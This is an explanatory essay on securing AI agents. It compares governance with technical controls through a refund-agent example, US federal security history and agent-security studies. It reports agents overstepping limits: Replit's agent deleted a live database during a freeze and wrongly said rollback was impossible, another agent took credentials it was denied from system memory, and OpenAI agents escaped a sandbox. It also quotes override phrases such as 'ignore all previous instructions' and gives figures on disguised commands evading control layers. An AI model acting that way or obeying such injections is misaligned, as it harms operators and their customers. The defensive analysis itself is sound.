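# Security governance and technical controls for AI agents: which matters more, and how organisations divide the work

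## Governance, technical controls and the question between them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a shell, an email account or a payment system. Organisations that deploy agents try to prevent them from doing damage through security governance and technical controls. Security governance is the set of policies, risk records, decision rights and reviews by which an organisation decides what its agents may do and who is accountable for them. A technical control is a mechanism in software or infrastructure that prevents, limits, detects or reverses an agent's action. Both take staff time and money, and practitioners disagree about which should get more.

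The vocabulary of security governance predates AI agents. The US standards agency NIST describes governance as setting an enterprise's objectives, giving direction towards them, and monitoring performance so that the strategy can change. Under the Govern function of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, an organisation establishes, communicates and monitors its strategy, expectations and policy for cybersecurity risk. People do this work in meetings and documents, without directly touching systems such as a payment system. Much of the argument over whether governance or technical controls matter more starts from that fact.

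### From a customer's message to a payment

A retailer's customer-support agent that can read accounts and issue refunds is enough to illustrate most of the dispute. It has the parts listed in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*: a model that makes the decisions, tools through which it acts, and instructions that tell it how to behave.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk run by an AI agent and sets out the procedure the agent should follow. The agent verifies the customer's identity, looks up the order, reads the refund policy for that item and checks whether the order is eligible. If it is, the agent refunds exactly the authorised amount; if not, it escalates the case. Then it replies to the customer. At each step the model reads what the last tool returned and picks the next call, and nothing in the environment forces it to follow this sequence. The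 refund tool pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility, as a real payment system would. When the amount is right, the customer gets the same reply either way, so an auditor who reads only the conversation cannot tell whether the agent checked eligibility.

An agent that takes messages from strangers can be attacked from the first message. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an agent reads to make it act against its user's or operator's wishes. OpenAI's example is a customer who types an order to ignore all previous instructions and refund $1,000. Crude versions of this can fail completely. In *Context2Agent Bench*, Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents build support agents for a simulated airline, then sent the support agents a question about a change fee with a "system override" attached that demanded a $500 travel credit. No agent issued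 the credit in 144 attempts (three crashed before acting), including 24 attempts by agents whose builders had left out the airline's rule against obeying such text. All the support agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the injected instruction was obvious.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support ticket on which the customer has commented that a staff member promised a full refund plus a discount. The comment contains no command for a filter to catch, only a claim that the agent might accept as fact. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends designing the workflow so that untrusted text never drives the agent directly, for instance by passing along only specific, checked fields.

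Excessive access causes harm later in the process, when the agent has powers or information that the refund did not require. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical case very close to this one. A company's agent sorts support tickets and fetches account information. The company adds a third-party scheduling component, grants it broad access at start-up and never checks that access again. An attacker compromises the component, uses account-management functions that should have required a fresh check on every request, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

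Read access alone can also lead to harm. In one exchange in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a support agent handling a refund reminds itself not to reveal the internal risk flags on the customer's profile, then describes them in its reply to the customer. The leak did not involve moving any money. The agent needed the flags to decide the case, so removing its access would not have been a simple fix.

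The remaining failure is the misunderstood task, in which an agent with proper access and no hidden instruction still gets the task wrong. Devanathan and colleagues built agents for a simulated airline that compensates passengers only for cancellations announced less than 72 hours ahead. When a customer with five days' notice asked them to "skip the usual steps", the agents paid in 27 of 36 attempts, every time on the first turn. Agents whose files contained the rule made 31 of the 36 attempts and paid in 23 of them. When a man asked for a family exception on his sister's booking, agents refunded him in 34 of 36 attempts. Another customer claimed that two passengers had flown and planned to correct the number to one in the next message. Agents mishandled that ticket in all 144 attempts, mostly because they issued the credit and the conversation ended before the correction could arrive.

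These counts come from single tickets repeated across many builds of the agent with simulated customers, so they don't give a failure rate for support agents in general. They do show that an agent's resistance to an obvious attack is poor evidence that it will resist a polite request.

### What each kind of work produces

Suppose the retailer now takes both kinds of work seriously. Its governance programme sets a policy that the agent may refund up to £200 to the original payment method and that a person must approve anything larger. The programme also adds an entry to the risk register, which lists each identified risk with its rating, owner and recorded treatment. The entry might read "agent refunds an ineligible customer; likely; moderate cost; treated by refund limit and weekly sample". The programme names an owner, say the head of customer operations, who must answer for the agent and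 has the authority to change or stop it. It also schedules a review, perhaps quarterly, of whether the £200 limit still makes sense and whether the agent still needs all its access.

The engineering team builds the controls that run in the system. Scoped credentials limit the agent to reading the account of the customer it is serving and calling the refund tool. A limit in code rejects any refund above £200, whatever the model's assessment of the customer's case. Logs record each tool call and its result. A stop switch immediately revokes the agent's credentials.

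A developer building a refund agent for online shops posted a question on a Shopify forum under the heading *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*. The developer asked whether merchants would be comfortable without manual approvals if refunds were capped at $200 or the order value, the agent paused automatically after a run of errors, and every action produced a receipt.

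A runtime guardrail is a technical control that allows, blocks, delays, changes or escalates an action while the agent is running. The £200 limit is a guardrail. The scoped credential is a constraint that engineers set beforehand, and the log only records what the agent does. *LedgerAgent* (2026) gives an example of a guardrail on a refund. The agent tried to refund a returned item to a credit card, although the customer had paid with a gift card. A check in code rejected the call and returned the reason. The agent explained the policy to the customer, who accepted a refund to the gift card. The agent then resubmitted the return, and the same check allowed it and logged it.

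Most items on the engineering list depend on governance decisions as well as code. An approval gate, for example, is a point at which an agent must wait for a person to permit an action. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) counts approval gates as technical controls but places thresholds, ownership and exceptions in the governance layer. The £200 rule needs code to enforce it, because the model may not follow an instruction reliably, and the code needs a policy that sets the amount and specifies who should receive the refund request.

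| Item | What someone must decide | What software must do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | The amount that triggers it, and who may approve | Hold the payment until approval arrives |
| Refund limit | The figure, and who may raise it | Reject any larger refund |
| Log | How long to keep it, and who reads it | Record every call where the agent cannot edit it |
| Stop switch | Who may use it, and on what grounds | Revoke the agent's credentials |

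Logs serve both governance and technical control. Together with test results and audits, they make up assurance evidence, which shows that a control exists, ran and had an effect. Quarterly reviews have little other evidence to rely on. Policy as code, which means writing a rule so that software can check and enforce it, deliberately combines governance and technical control. Koch proposes a method for deciding which rules suit this approach.

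### Three readings of "which matters more"

People who argue over whether governance or technical controls matter more are often answering different questions.

One question is what can stop an agent at the moment it acts, for example just before it pays a wrongful refund. Only a control in the path of the payment can do this, which means code or a person whose approval the code requires. A policy in a shared folder can't stop the payment, and even a policy copied into the agent's own files can only influence what the agent does. The airline agents, for example, had the 72-hour rule and paid anyway. Experiments can settle this kind of question, because a researcher can add or remove a control and count the bad payments.

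Where a manager should put the next hour or pound depends on what the organisation already has. A retailer with a thorough risk register but no refund limit would do well to spend an afternoon writing one. Another retailer may have a dozen guardrails, all set up by an engineer who has since left, and should probably put someone in charge of them before building more.

The remaining way to read the question is which must exist before the other can work. Someone with authority has to set the £200 limit before an engineer can enforce it. The Australian Signals Directorate wants system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when human approval is necessary. But governance also depends on technical controls. Reviewers have nothing to examine if there are no logs, and an owner who takes the blame for an agent can't halt it without a stop switch.

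Someone who says that governance comes first may mean only that an organisation has to decide what an agent may do before anyone writes the code to enforce that decision. This is compatible with the view that only the code stops the agent from doing what it shouldn't.

### Substitutes and complements

Two terms from economics make the budget question more exact. Two measures are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if having one makes the other more valuable. In a simple setting, S(g) is the money a governance measure saves alone, S(t) is the money a technical control saves alone, and S(g,t) is the money they save together. They are then substitutes when S(g,t) is less than S(g) + S(t), and complements when it is more.

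The following numbers are invented. With no safeguards at all, the refund agent loses the retailer £10,000 a month in wrongful refunds.

| Pair of measures (invented figures) | Governance measure alone saves | Technical control alone saves | Both together save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-morning review of large refunds; refund limit in code | £5,000 | £6,000 | £7,000 |
| Owner with authority to stop the agent; alert on odd refund patterns | £500 | £500 | £6,000 |

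The review and the limit are substitutes, because they catch mostly the same refunds. The review would add £5,000 a month on its own, but it adds only £1,000 once the limit is in place. The owner and the alert are complements. An alert does very little if nobody watches the mailbox it goes to, and an owner with no alert doesn't learn of trouble until the month-end accounts. When the alert is in place, the owner adds £5,500. It makes little sense to ask which of those two matters more, since £5,000 of their combined £6,000 depends on having both.

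Security engineers use two terms that loosely match the economists' substitutes and complements, though NIST does not make the comparison. The glossary of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* defines compensating controls, which an organisation uses in place of the standard ones for comparable protection, and these behave like substitutes. It also defines a "capability", a combination of mutually reinforcing controls that work by technical, physical and procedural means, which behaves like a set of complements.

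Governance can be indispensable to technical controls and still take up staff time that would have gone into building them. If the retailer has one security engineer with one free week, and either half of the owner-and-alert pair would take the whole week, that week's work is worth £500 a month whichever half the engineer does.

### The two rival claims

The first claim is that governance work crowds out engineering. In TechRadar's *A live operational risk*, Steve Wilson of the security vendor Exabeam describes a "checklist trap" in which organisations adopt a framework, mark the risk "mitigated" in the register and leave the agent running with broad permissions and no behavioural monitoring. He adds that the paperwork is itself dangerous because it creates confidence in controls that nobody has enforced.

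The opposing view is that controls fail when nobody is accountable for them. Microsoft, which sells products for managing agents, argues that every agent needs a human sponsor to review its permissions and confirm that it is still needed, and that agents without one become "active but unmanaged". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also call strong governance, explicit accountability, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites" for using agents.

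## The case that governance work displaces engineering

Wilson argues in TechRadar that since 2023 organisations have adopted AI governance frameworks faster than the technical controls those frameworks describe. They write principles, publish guidelines and set up review boards, but stall when someone has to turn a policy into running software. His example is a support agent much like the retailer's. It has narrow permissions on paper, but it works around the clock across several systems and has more access than anyone intended. The people in charge may not find out until something goes wrong.

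Wilson has a commercial interest in this argument. He is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, according to his Dataversity author page, *Steve Wilson*. In an interview for Alice's *Securing Agentic AI*, he described the company's work on "agent behavioral analytics", which is roughly the monitoring he tells readers they lack. But he also thinks the principles in existing governance frameworks are sound, and he wants every agent in production to have a named owner.

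QA, a training company, makes the case more bluntly in a post it sponsored on the blog of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers. The post isn't ISACA's own position. QA argues that governance frameworks "do not execute at runtime", and describes an evaluation in which testers denied an agent the credentials its task required and the agent took them from system memory. Like the airline agents that paid despite the 72-hour rule, this agent ignored a prohibition, but that doesn't show that writing the prohibition took up engineering time. QA also complains of underinvestment in secure architecture, but it contrasts this with spending on smarter models rather than on governance.

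Bain, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, calls the controls most organisations have for generative AI "documents and meetings", meaning intake assessments, governance forums and requests to architecture review boards. Bain grants that these help, but not when hundreds of agents act thousands of times a day. Yet it also calls the distance between policy and behaviour "a governance gap before it is a technology gap", because someone has to settle accountability and funding. The crowding out Bain describes is among AI projects rather than between governance and engineering. It argues that controls get built when fewer initiatives compete for attention.

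Wilson, QA and Bain give no figures for staff or money that moved from engineering to governance. They describe organisations with a lot of policy and few controls, but a simpler explanation for that is that policies take less time to write than controls take to build.

### When paperwork costs an organisation its controls

Governance work displaces engineering only if both draw on the same people or money and the paperwork leads to few new controls. The loss probably lasts only if managers also treat the paperwork as protection, because otherwise they would notice the missing controls and pay someone to build them.

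Suppose an hour of governance work takes *d* hours away from engineers, who build *a* controls per hour, and leads to *b* new controls. Each hour of governance then changes the number of controls by *b* − *ad*, so governance displaces engineering when *b* is smaller than *ad*.

In an example with invented figures, engineers at the retailer with the refund agent need ten hours to build a control, so a is 0.1. Each hour of risk review takes half an hour of an engineer's time, so d is 0.5. A 20-hour review therefore takes ten engineering hours, enough to build one control, and makes up for that loss if it prompts one that nobody would otherwise have built. If a regulator's demand brings in money for extra staff, d falls towards zero and reviews displace little engineering. If managers read "mitigated" in the register and cancel engineering they would have funded, d can rise above one.

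The calculation counts all controls as equally useful and leaves out the benefits of governance that aren't controls, such as having an owner who reads the alerts. But it does show that having a lot of policy proves very little by itself. One also needs to know what other work the hours spent on it came from and what the policy led people to build.

Computer security had this argument long before AI agents, and it left a trail of budgets, audits and breaches.

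### The same people and money

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) required US federal agencies to run security programmes and report on them every year. Part of the work was certification and accreditation, in which an agency reviewed the protections on a system every three years and a senior official accepted the risk of running it.

By 2009 the expense had attracted attention in Congress. At a hearing published as *More Security, Less Waste* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2010), Senator Thomas Carper put the cost of certification and accreditation at about $1.3 billion a year across the government. He told the witnesses that "writing a report about security is not the same as investing in security". John Streufert, the State Department's chief information security officer, testified that his department had spent $133 million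 over six years on such studies for 150 major systems. They ran to 95,000 pages, at roughly $1,400 a page. Carper gave a figure of $38 million for three years of State's reports, so the yearly cost either varied a great deal or depended on what was counted.

The studies used people as well as money. The Foreign Service Journal (2005) reported that a team of 155 carried out State's first round between May 2003 and September 2004, and that many of them were on loan from the department's Bureau of Diplomatic Security. About 80 people supported the work after that. The bureau also monitored State's networks for intrusions and handled security incidents, according to *Information Security* (2011), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The loans may therefore have left fewer people defending the department's networks. But the bureau also protects foreign dignitaries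 and investigates passport fraud, so some of the borrowed staff could have come from those jobs.

Streufert (2010) made the displacement claim outright in *Federal Information Security*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee, which described manual processes and compliance checks that had "competed with" the secure adoption of newer web technologies. He had told senators that it would take him eight months to produce one 2,000-page set of documents for the third time, although his staff already collected many of the same data every two to fifteen days. He was promoting a programme to replace the paperwork, but he ran both and was better placed than most to know how much work the reports took.

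Nobody could have extended the claim to the whole government at the time, because the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversaw agencies' reporting under the law, had collected only totals for security spending. Vivek Kundra, the federal chief information officer, told the Senate committee that this was one of the most shocking things his office had found. Without a breakdown, OMB couldn't compare agencies' spending on reports with their spending on defences.

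Private organisations also assign many people to compliance. One that took part in the research for Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues' *Compliance Cautions* (2020) had 10% of its workforce working solely on it. Whether this displaced engineering depends on what those people would otherwise have been doing. Regulators can impose heavy fines, and *Compliance Cautions* mentions an energy company that had to pay $10 million. If fear of a fine created the jobs, abolishing the standard would probably end them rather than turn the compliance staff into engineers.

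A mandate can also require organisations to spend money on controls. US legislation sets a baseline for IT security spending in healthcare, as Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) note in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* Much compliance work is also itself engineering, even when it is done to satisfy an auditor. The standards that essential services must follow call for measures such as encrypting stored data and disabling accounts that employees no longer need, as Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Above and Beyond*.

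### From paper to controls

The State Department's own security tests suggest that some fairly obvious holes remained despite its reports. When testers tried to break into the department's networks, 80% of their successful attacks used vulnerabilities that NIST had already listed in a public database. Gregory Wilshusen, who directed GAO's work on information security, told the Senate committee that his auditors often found similar unpatched systems at other agencies. He also cited private reports of successful attacks through flaws for which a patch had been available for at least six months.

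This doesn't show what the networks would have looked like without certification, and they might have been worse. But a review every three years could not keep up with flaws that appear all the time. The annual reports were also flawed, because OMB's measures mostly tracked whether an agency had a control, Wilshusen said, rather than how well it worked. Agencies then collected mainly that kind of measure because OMB asked for it.

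Wilshusen argued, however, that proper certification involves work an agency needs to do anyway: assessing its risks, choosing controls, training staff, testing the controls and repairing what fails. An agency benefits from certification if it does this work, but not if it only fills in the form, so b, in the terms used above, depends on how the agency carries out the paperwork. State's certification work also had an unplanned use. When the department built an automated system to score its computers, it drew on data that staff were already gathering for other purposes, including the certification reports.

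An organisation can also do everything a standard demands and still have security gaps. Stevens and five other researchers went line by line through three US standards, covering federal tax information, payment cards and the electric grid, looking for places where literal compliance would leave an organisation insecure. All six read the tax standard independently, then divided up the other two. They found 148 problems. Some requirements could not be enforced as written, and others left out steps or allowed more than one reading.

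Stevens and colleagues then showed 49 of the problems to four experts, among them a co-author of the electric-grid framework and a member of the payment-card standards council. The experts confirmed 36 from their own experience, called 10 plausible and rejected three. The same high rate of agreement can't be assumed for all 148 problems, because the researchers prioritised the riskiest ones when choosing which to show. However, the experts worked in compliance themselves, so they had some reason to judge the standards leniently.

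These results tell us more about the quality of the rules than about whether governance work displaces engineering. The researchers assumed perfect compliance and looked for the problems that would remain, so they didn't measure how many controls the standards had produced or what those controls had prevented. A better-written standard would fix some of the problems, and the payment-card council changed its standard once in response to the study.

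Full compliance is also rare, at least for payment cards, where only 32.4% of organisations fully met the card standard in 2022, according to Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*. They also cite earlier work showing that the standard can reduce card fraud. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) found the standard comprehensive but its enforcement far weaker than its text. If so, the card industry's problem is weak enforcement of the controls the rules require, more than rules displacing controls. Park and Hastings accordingly recommend more governance, through an independent supervisory authority and tougher non-monetary sanctions.

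The hospital study by Angst and colleagues comes closest to testing whether outward compliance weakens security. It uses a distinction from the sociology of organisations between substantive and symbolic adoption. A hospital adopts a practice substantively when it builds the practice into its daily work, and symbolically when it takes it up to look legitimate but keeps it separate from what staff do.

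The researchers combined three sources of data on more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. Because they had no direct measure of symbolic adoption, they used a growth mixture model, which groups hospitals by how their likelihood of a breach changes over time. The model produced two groups, which the researchers labelled symbolic and substantive based on theory and the hospitals' characteristics. Hospitals in the symbolic group tended to be smaller, older and for-profit, and to belong to smaller health systems. They were also more often faith-based and less often academic.

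Spending on IT security reduced breaches only at hospitals in the substantive group, and the reduction took time. Across all the hospitals, using more security technology did not directly reduce breaches, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

The harm that the study attributes to symbolic adoption could lend Wilson some support, but it does not show that tools matter more than policies. Angst and colleagues' examples of symbolic adoption include technology, such as an outdated form of wireless encryption or a product that a hospital installs and never connects to its other systems. A hospital can buy software for show as easily as it can write a policy for show. The label "symbolic" is also open to doubt, because small hospitals may have fewer skilled staff, which could produce the same pattern of breaches even if they adopted nothing for show.

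Some lawyers reply that paperwork fails to produce controls mainly when it comes late. In Data Protection Report, they criticise governance stuck onto a finished agent "like a Band-Aid" and argue that developers should set the agent's permitted actions in code from the start. They add that a compliance or procurement lawyer may be the first person in the organisation to insist on this, and suggest that the lawyer ask what the system may and may not do and how it enforces those limits. These lawyers also have an interest in recommending a larger role for their profession, but a review that covers enforcement does seem more likely to produce a control than one that stops at the policy.

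### Paper as protection

Streufert told the Senate committee that State's reports were extremely accurate but went out of date within days, which could give people "a false sense of security". Kundra said the files in the storeroom were far more secure than the systems they were supposed to protect. He also said that many agencies were treating certification as a three-year exercise when they should have been monitoring their systems continuously.

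Audits can encourage the same habit in companies. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens and colleagues write that many organisations attend to compliance just before an audit and neglect it until the next one. Their example is the US retailer Target, which auditors certified under the payment-card standard in September 2013 and which suffered a massive data breach that November. All four of their experts had seen auditors use a standard as a line-by-line checklist, although NIST insists that such programmes should not be used that way.

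A manager may have good reason to value the certificate, because it can help protect the company from legal liability. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) explains that Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they implement appropriate controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The law requires companies to implement the controls, not just document them, but it still gives managers a reason to stop at whatever a court would accept, which may not be enough to stop an intruder.

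Security professionals seem to doubt that compliance makes an organisation secure. For *Above and Beyond*, Stevens and colleagues surveyed 40 of them across six US essential-service sectors. Only 10 thought compliance programmes were enough to establish even baseline security, and 37 said their organisations had gone beyond what they believed compliance required. Common additions included multi-factor authentication, tools that detect attacks on individual computers, and regular reviews of who has access.

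The survey rules out only the extreme version of the claim, that compliance brings engineering to a halt. An organisation can add controls beyond the standard and still build fewer than it would have built without the compliance work. The sample may also favour organisations that take security seriously, because the researchers recruited through personal contacts, mailing lists and social media, and security professionals who volunteer for such a survey may well work at such places. Respondents were also reporting on their own organisations.

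### What changed at the State Department

In the year to July 2009 State added an automated scoring programme, iPost, to its reports. iPost collected data from scanning tools and gave each computer risk points for its weaknesses. A missing critical patch added 10 points and a missing standard application added 5. Computers that repeatedly missed their scans also collected points, which made it harder to improve a score by avoiding scans. iPost averaged the points across each site's computers and converted the average into a letter grade, which went to administrators and senior managers.

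Streufert testified that measured risk on the main unclassified network fell by 89% at domestic sites and nearly 90% overseas in that first year. Scores then held roughly steady, and the department decided to make the same grades three times harder to earn.

The improvement was real, but the data were too limited to support the percentages. GAO found that iPost helped staff find and fix weaknesses faster. Of 20 officials who told GAO they had changed how they rolled out patches, 16 said iPost had influenced them, but only 40 of the 73 sites surveyed replied and the sample was not representative. The scores covered Windows computers and left out routers, switches and databases. Of 120 weekly scans that GAO checked at 15 sites, only 7% had reached every Windows machine at the site, and 28% had reached fewer than 40% of them. GAO also warned that a score could fall for reasons unrelated to security,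 such as when the department curved the scores or moved responsibility for a weakness to another office.

State's experience is weaker evidence that governance work displaces engineering than it first appears. The department built iPost while it was still paying for certification, and its CISO told GAO that the software was never meant to replace certification entirely. So the reports had not used up all the resources the department needed for engineering. They may have delayed the work or kept it small, but the testimony is not enough to tell.

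iPost was also a governance programme as much as a technical one. Scanners found the weaknesses, but people fixed them, and monthly grades gave those people a reason to. Streufert credited support from the under secretary for management and a coalition of 11 organisations inside the department. Admirers of the programme sometimes cite it as proof that grading named managers works, and that goes a little too far. iPost graded sites. It usually identified the local administrators of each computer, but it did not name the person responsible for a whole site, and when GAO asked State who those people were, some of the answers were wrong. Between April 2009 and March 2010 the department sent warning letters to 62 of 483 sites, missed six others that should have received one, and failed to send follow-up letters to 33.

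GAO recommended that iPost identify the responsible person at each site, and State disagreed. GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented, though by 2015 State had a report that flagged sites with low grades.

State also resisted a request to document the controls that kept iPost's data accurate. Dark Reading's *State Department, Auditors Clash On IT Security Monitoring* reports that the department said its software changed hundreds of times a week, so the documents would soon be out of date. Streufert had made the same reasonable objection to the certification reports. But the lack of records left outsiders unable to tell whether the replacement for those reports worked. State later told GAO that it checked its scans daily and tracked how many succeeded, but GAO could not verify this because the department didn't supply enough evidence.

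Streufert himself had warned the senators against dropping the old paper-based methods too soon. He said the worst mistake would be to end up doing less than before, and he wanted a stronger system in place first.

### Carrying the argument over to agents

The problem with snapshots is worse for agents. State's reports were out of date within days because its computers changed. An agent's instructions, data sources and tools also change, and Bain points out that an outside supplier may update a tool or model without telling the organisation that uses it. A risk assessment of the refund agent could be wrong by the following week even if nobody at the retailer has changed anything.

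The State Department's remedy is harder to copy. iPost could score computers against a public catalogue of known flaws, each with an agreed severity. No catalogue can show whether the retailer's agent has too much access, because that depends on what the retailer wants the agent to do. Someone has to decide that first, as with the £200 limit. Wilson asks for a specific, tested list of permitted actions for every agent, which he would presumably call engineering and an auditor would call governance.

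A study of displacement in agent security would need to follow the same teams over time. Researchers could record the hours engineers spend on reviews and registers, and count how many of each agent's limits hold when someone tries to break them. They could compare organisations subject to a new reporting duty with similar ones that are exempt. If engineering hours and the number of working limits both fell where the duty applied, governance would have displaced engineering, but if more limits worked despite the lost hours, the reviews would have been worth the engineers' time.

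The retailer could run a small version of this test on itself. For each register entry marked "mitigated", it would attempt the forbidden action on a test copy of the agent and record how many engineering hours went into the entry and how many into the control.

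## What technical controls do when an agent acts

When the retailer attempts a forbidden refund on its test copy, several controls could stop it. The agent may have no credential for that account. A filter may catch the customer's hidden instruction before the model reads it, or a check on the refund tool may reject the amount. If the refund goes through, the retailer can still find the payment in its log, try to reverse it, and stop the agent. These controls check different information, so one may catch a mistake that another misses.

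### Replit's deletion of SaaStr's database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the app's live database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change.

According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, and Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The freeze existed only as those messages, because Replit offered no way to enforce one. The agent also had direct access to the production database. SaaStr had not realised that Replit used the same database for testing and live data.

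The agent later wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty query results, but a model's explanation after the event is poor evidence of what led to the deletion. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data. SaaStr calls this deception, but also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the agent may simply have been wrong.

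Within days Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit planned to extend the separation to every app within weeks, without users having to do anything. Of the three changes, only the separation keeps live data out of the agent's reach while it works. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

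SaaStr's rule was clear, and the person who set it had been working with the agent for nine days, but the rule did not change what the agent's credentials allowed it to do.

### What the agent can reach

An access control checks whether an identity has permission to use the resource it requests. The check doesn't depend on why the agent wants the resource, so a confused agent and a hijacked one get the same result. Isolation applies the same idea to a whole environment. A sandbox, for example, confines a program to certain folders or network addresses.

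According to Replit's current documentation, its agent can edit the development database but can only read the production database, through a read-only copy. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database reach the production database only when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them.

Access controls can fail when an agent has a second route to the same data. Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so both apps used the same database. Replit shut those shared databases down in June 2026, almost a year after SaaStr's loss. Users can also connect an app to an outside database, and Replit's separation of its own two databases presumably doesn't protect that one. Isolation can also fail outright, as it did when OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the AI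 platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines that incident.

Permissions can also govern what an agent retrieves. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business AWS, Eric Johnson of the security training organisation SANS and three AWS colleagues. They argue that if a person can't open a record in the ordinary app, an agent acting for that person shouldn't be able to fetch it either. The database should apply that limit before any results reach the model, because a user can prompt a model into revealing something it was instructed to keep secret. AWS sells security products, but this advice mostly extends access rules that companies already have.

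### What the agent reads

An input filter estimates whether text from a customer, a web page or a tool contains instructions aimed at the model, then passes, flags or removes the text. A false claim, such as the invented refund promise in the Era benchmark, gives it little to detect, and the SaaStr case involved no hostile text.

Data-flow tracking checks where information came from rather than how it is worded. Software labels each piece of data with its source and keeps the label attached as the agent works. Before an action, it checks whether data from that source may influence the action or leave the organisation through it. The refund agent could then use a customer's message to look up an order but not to set the amount or destination of a payment. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes one such design, CaMeL, in which one model works only from trusted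 instructions, another handles untrusted data, and a purpose-built interpreter limits what the data can be used for.

Tracking fails if someone labels an unreliable source as trusted. It also can't help when every source is legitimate and the agent picks the wrong database.

Rittenhouse and Johnson suggest reducing the need for such controls by never combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in one agent. The retailer's agent combines all three by design, since it reads strangers' messages, looks up customers' accounts and writes replies. The retailer could split the work so that the component that reads messages has no access to account data, but it would then have to decide what information can pass between the two components.

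### What the agent tries to do

A tool check is a runtime guardrail that compares a proposed call and its arguments, such as "refund, order 1182, £150", with a policy. The check can be set to default-deny, so that it blocks every call that no rule permits. Help Net Security reports that the AWS and SANS guidance treats this as the most important design pattern for agent security.

The check can use only the information in the policy and the call. A £200 limit allows a £150 refund to an ineligible customer, and it allows five of them unless the check also keeps a running total. Some calls look harmless but cause harm when a person acts on their output. Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a software vendor's list of incidents, describes a Meta engineer who asked an internal agent to analyse a question on a company forum. The agent posted its answer without approval, and a second employee followed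 the advice, which led to a data breach.

Jing measured what a series of such checks adds. The design adapts separation of duties, an old accounting principle that whoever proposes a payment should not also approve it. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor runs only what the gate has passed, and an auditor reviews the record. The gate is ordinary code with 17 rules, so its decision on a given action doesn't depend on which model proposed it.

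The benchmark has 313 cases. Its main measure uses 117 dangerous commands, each in a disguise meant to get past the rules.

| Checks between the agent and the computer | Disguised commands that got through |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Gate that matches text | 43.6% |
| Full separation of duties | 30.8% |
| Full separation of duties plus sandbox | 7.7% |

The sandbox removed three quarters of what the rest of the system had let through. It works on the files a command touches, so disguising the command's text is less effective.

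The last figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran commands against the real one, 5 of the 66 that could test it took effect, or 7.6%. The simulation had also predicted five, but none of them were the same commands. One of the commands that took effect deleted a file outside the permitted workspace, because the sandbox restricted deletions only on the drive that held the workspace. A retailer that relied on the simulation would have known roughly how many commands could get past its sandbox, but not which ones.

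The full system with the sandbox also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 22%. The six exclude five refusals from Jing's raw count of 11 that came from a flaw in the simulation, which treated reading a file as writing to it. The gate refused no legitimate tasks. The six refusals happened because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of places where the agent could write, so the sandbox blocked work that the gate had approved.

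Jing also gave three models a written instruction to seek approval before any dangerous action, with no other control. They permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations. This probably overstates how often they ignored the instruction, because Jing counts a request for approval as permission, assuming that an unattended agent would approve its own request. The models' inconsistency is stronger evidence against relying on the instruction. When a model was given the same case five times, at the setting meant to minimise randomness, it reached the same decision every time in only 49% to 71% of cases.

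An approval can also fail to protect against tampering if it covers only the description of an action and not the file that carries it out. In an early version of Jing's system, someone could change the file between approval and execution. The system blocked 61.3% of such tampering at first, and 90.3% once it checked the file just before running it. Jing found this flaw and three others by running attacks, after design reviews had missed them.

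The experiment ran on one Windows machine, and its only author built the system and wrote the attacks, so the relative effect of the layers is probably more informative than the exact percentages.

### What happens afterwards

A log does not prevent an agent's actions by itself, and it can fail without anyone noticing. When two processes wrote to Jing's log at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight processes the loss rose to 31.32%. Making the processes take turns stopped the loss in later tests, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. A busy retailer that runs many copies of its agent could lose records this way even if its log appeared to work in a demonstration.

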